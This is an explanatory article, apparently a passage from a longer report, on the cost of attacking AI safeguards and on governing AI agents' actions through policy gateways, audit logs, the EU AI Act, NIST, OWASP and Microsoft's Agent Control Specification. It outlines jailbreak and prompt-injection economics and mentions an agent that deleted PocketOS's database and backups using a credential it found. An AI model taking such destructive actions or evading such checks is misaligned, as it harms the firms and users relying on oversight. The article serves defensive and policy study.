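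The cost of an attack may still be too low. Of the defences that failed in Deep and colleagues' test, the one that lasted longest fell after 277 rounds, or 2,770 attempts. If each attempt cost one cent in computing, the attack would cost about $28. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day.

The reply is most convincing when the attacker has to repeat the work for every target and the defender can respond. A jailbreaker with a verified account is in roughly this position. OpenAI adds "offline detection and threat disruption" to its models' refusals and its classifiers, so an attacker who gets one answer may still lose the account later. If the company also retrains its classifier, the attacker has to start searching again. But by then the attacker may already have the one answer they needed, and banning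 the account doesn't remove it from their hands.

Tightening a control against crafted inputs also leads to refusals for legitimate users. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. The retrained detector for web agents would also refuse some legitimate requests.

Prompt injection is a harder test, because an attacker can search once and reuse the result. Suppose the search costs $5,000, the resulting email works on 1% of assistants, and each success brings in $100. Each email then earns $1 on average, so the attacker breaks even after 5,000 emails, ignoring the small cost of sending them. Making the search ten times as expensive would raise this to 50,000 emails, as would limiting each payment to $10. A better search program could bring the search cost back down, but it could not raise the payment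 limit.

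## Who sets the rules, and what do standards and laws require?

A $10 payment limit holds no matter what text an attacker writes, but a manager can raise it to $10,000 in a minute. A technical check like this becomes a form of governance when someone has the authority to set the rule, someone is accountable for the results, and a record lets others review both.

Companies often have a check on their AI systems' actions, but according to an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, most have not settled who is responsible for stopping those actions. The article recommends that security staff decide what to control and when to involve a person, platform engineers build and run the check, and application teams connect their agents to it.

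### Four sets of rules for one email

When the mail assistant sends Priya the budget summary, at least four parties may have rules about it.

| Who sets the rule | Example | What they know best |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | No help with breaking into computers | Misuse across many customers |
| The firm that uses the assistant | Send mail only to colleagues | Its staff and projects |
| The data's owner, here the finance director | Never release individual salaries | What the records contain |
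| The user | Send this summary only to Priya | The purpose of the task |

The simplest way to combine these rules is to let an action go ahead only if every party allows it:

allowed = provider ∩ firm ∩ data owner ∩ user

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the summary to an outside accountant instead. The firm's rule doesn't allow this, so the assistant can't send it. The firm could change its own rule but not the provider's rules, though the provider may relax some of those for customers it approves.

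Millstone and colleagues built a gateway that combines two of these sets of rules, the data owner's and the agent builder's. It can permit a call, deny it, or defer it until somebody outside the agent decides. That approver may release a deferred call but can't overturn the owner's denial. The researchers prove that the order in which the rules match doesn't affect the result, and that the agent's policy can't widen the owner's limit.

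The proof assumes that the gateway gets the agent's identity from the platform, not from the agent. Otherwise, an agent could avoid its own narrower policy and get everything the owner allows. The proof can't show that the owner chose the right limit.

Applying the strictest rule resolves conflicts between permissions, but not between duties. If one rule requires the firm to keep a record for six months and another requires it to delete the same record after one month, no setting satisfies both. Somebody with authority over both rules has to notice the conflict and choose between them. Baracaldo found policies scattered across model training, filters, agent workflows and access controls, with "no unified view across layers".

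### What a useful record contains

A transcript of the employee's chat would show that the assistant refused to write to the accountant, but not which rule stopped it or who could change that rule. ISACA's article recommends recording the whole chain of execution, from the person who made the request to the final action. For the blocked email, an illustrative record might look like this:

```
time             4 December 2026, 10:42:07
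user             employee 1182
agent            mail assistant, acting for employee 1182
task             send the budget summary to the accountant
data used        budget document (label: internal)
proposed action  send_email to accounts@outside.example
rule applied     company mail policy, version 14
decision         deny: recipient is outside the firm
approval         none requested
outcome          no email sent
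```

The version number lets a reviewer judge the decision by the rule in force that morning, even if the firm has since rewritten it.

A record is only useful if nobody can quietly alter it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit keeps a "hash-chained" log of every attempted tool call, policy decision and outcome. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

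hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody edits an old record, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate them all, so the firm should also keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach. The chain can't reveal an action that the software never logged, such as a request that bypassed the gateway.

### The privacy cost

A fuller log reveals more about the people in it. Prompts may mention an illness or a complaint about a manager, and tool calls contain recipients, file names and the text of messages. An employer can search the log for purposes unrelated to security, and anyone who steals it gets all of this information at once.

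The firm can reduce this risk by keeping records of the decision and the rule for longer than the text. How much text it needs depends on the control. Exact rules tend to require less surveillance than classifiers, because a reviewer can check a rule about recipients from the recipient's address alone but has to read the message to check whether a classifier was right to block it.

Storing hashes in place of names gives limited protection unless the firm also uses a secret key. Without one, anyone with the staff directory can hash every address in it and look for matches.

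### Recording an action is not stopping it

ISACA's article describes an employee who asks an assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction. The assistant retrieves documents the employee isn't cleared to read. A log would help an investigator afterwards, but only a check before the reply could keep the contents from the employee. The check could block the reply, refer it to a person, or let the assistant continue without the restricted documents.

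According to the article, most companies have "instrumentation without intervention", though it gives no figures. They may even have software that scores the risk of each action (a "decision point" in older access control terms), but they have nothing that uses the score to allow or block the action (an "enforcement point").

A person watching the log is a poor substitute for a check. An agent deleted PocketOS's database and its backups in nine seconds, so even an attentive supervisor with a stop button would probably have been too late.

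### What binds companies and what doesn't

Laws and standards differ in whether companies must follow them and in how directly they deal with individual requests.

| Instrument | Binding on companies? | Does it name checks on individual requests or actions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; it requires logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system |
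| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual images | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, as examples in an explanatory recital |
| NIST's work on agents | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Yes, mostly as topics and questions |
| OWASP's risk lists | No | They name the risks that such checks address |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | No | Yes, in detail |

### The EU's duties on logging and oversight

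The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while an office mail assistant probably would not. High-risk systems also include AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

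In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for the products. A system already on the market by its date does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

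The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

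The EU AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it or puts it into service under their own name, from its deployer, who uses it. A firm that builds its own hiring agent on a hosted model could be both. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers have the same duty (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The firm has to work out when another law overrides the six-month minimum.

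The phrase "under their control" matters for agents because the model's host may have the prompts while the firm has the tool calls, so neither has the complete record. The amended Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the system's provider. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

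The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The design must also let overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which matters because people readily approve an agent's requests. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

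None of this requires a check before each tool call. The closest wording is in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty by itself. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Authorities must consider a company's size when setting the fine.

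### A ban that does mention prompt guardrails

The Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

The provider of an ordinary image generator violates the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". A recital gives examples of suitable measures, including "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but providers may choose others.

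Under the same recital, the measures should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider also has to correct misuse that people observe or report. A filter tested only on a fixed list of prompts would be hard to justify under this standard, because adaptive attacks often beat such filters.

### NIST asks questions, OWASP lists risks

NIST, the US standards institute, is still developing its guidance for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project's topics include distinguishing agents from people, delegating access, logging actions, and tracking the provenance of prompts and other data.

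Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable", how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. Another is whether a user may see the combined result when an agent merges data from several sources. The proposed project would start with agents inside a company and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, although those agents are arguably the harder case.

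The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November talk on NIST's next steps. NIST staff also began a series of blog posts on the subject, which continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Other NIST work is more specific. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens, the kind of credential that the PocketOS agent found and misused. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The original proposal from NIST (2025) included single agents and groups of agents, and NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The project could make a real difference because an overlay for agents could require a reference monitor,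 which the catalogue's baselines do not.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a top ten list for MCP and another for agents. The MCP list includes exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time, weak authorisation, and missing audit records. Developers can check their designs against it, but a company can't measure its safety by counting the risks it has addressed.

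Microsoft says its toolkit fully covers seven of the ten MCP risks and partly covers the other three. Those three include exposed credentials and "intent flow subversion", in which malicious instructions change an agent's reasoning partway through a task. The seven-out-of-ten count makes the coverage sound better than it is, because tokens with too much access and prompt injections are among the most serious threats to an agent.

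### A common format for rules

A company that uses several agent frameworks may have to rewrite the same rule for each one. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format meant to avoid this. It defines eight points at which software can consult a policy: when the agent starts and shuts down, when the user's input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final reply.

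If the mail assistant tried to write to the outside accountant, the check would go like this:

1. The software that runs the agent, called the host, pauses before the tool call. It gives ACS a snapshot of the situation, which may include the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data.
2. ACS converts the snapshot into a standard input. It adds the tool's security labels and evidence from any classifiers the firm uses.
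3. A policy engine applies the firm's rule and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate.
4. The host carries out the verdict. If the policy fails to run, ACS has a standard procedure for failing closed, so that an error does not let the email through.

ACS therefore standardises when a check happens, what information the policy receives, and what decisions it can return. The firm supplies the rule itself, which it can write in an existing policy language such as Rego. In Microsoft's example, a Python program and a Node program load the same file and both block an email to someone outside the company.

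The two programs get the same verdict because they provide the same snapshot. ACS stores nothing between checks, so a rule such as "send nothing outside after reading a confidential file" works only if the host includes the earlier reading in the snapshot. If one product includes it and another doesn't, the same rule could block an email in the first and allow it in the second. Microsoft's published tests compare verdicts for identical snapshots, so they would not detect this difference. ACS also relies on the host to pause for a check at every relevant point and enforce the verdict, which is the old problem of complete mediation.

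### Do rules that people can audit make AI use safer?

Microsoft's main argument for a common format is that it gives a security team one place to write, revise and audit its rules. Explicit rules also allow tests that a prompt can't. The NOMOS researchers, for example, caught a faulty draft rule by replaying it over recorded conversations, which showed its effects more exactly than reading a prompt could have.

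Baracaldo warns that new ways of enforcing policy can create "a false sense of security and compliance", especially when a company writes a rule in plain language and asks a model to follow it. Machines also can't currently enforce the EU's data protection law as written, so people have to break it into smaller rules, and they may leave something out. An auditor could then find that every rule works and still miss a breach of the law.

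Paperwork can also create false confidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting what they may decide, what triggers their involvement, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would not show whether the reviewer notices dangerous requests, but a company could test this by including some harmless test cases that the reviewer should reject.

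The objection about surveillance is harder to answer because good audits need data. NOMOS could find the faulty rule only because it had conversations to replay. Simulated conversations can serve for some tests, but may lack the unusual requests that real employees make. EU law at least requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and the amended Act confirms that privacy law still applies to the personal data involved.

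Critics also worry that these controls give large providers more power. ISACA's article notes that if a provider doesn't expose the steps an agent takes, its customers may be unable to intervene. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) adds that compliance costs are a greater burden for smaller firms. The EU has tried to reduce this burden by letting smaller companies submit simpler technical documentation.

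A shared format such as ACS could give customers back some power by letting them change agent frameworks without rewriting their rules, but it gives them no say over the provider's own restrictions. The AI Act's logging and oversight duties don't help with this either, because they give customers no right to appeal when a provider refuses a legitimate request.
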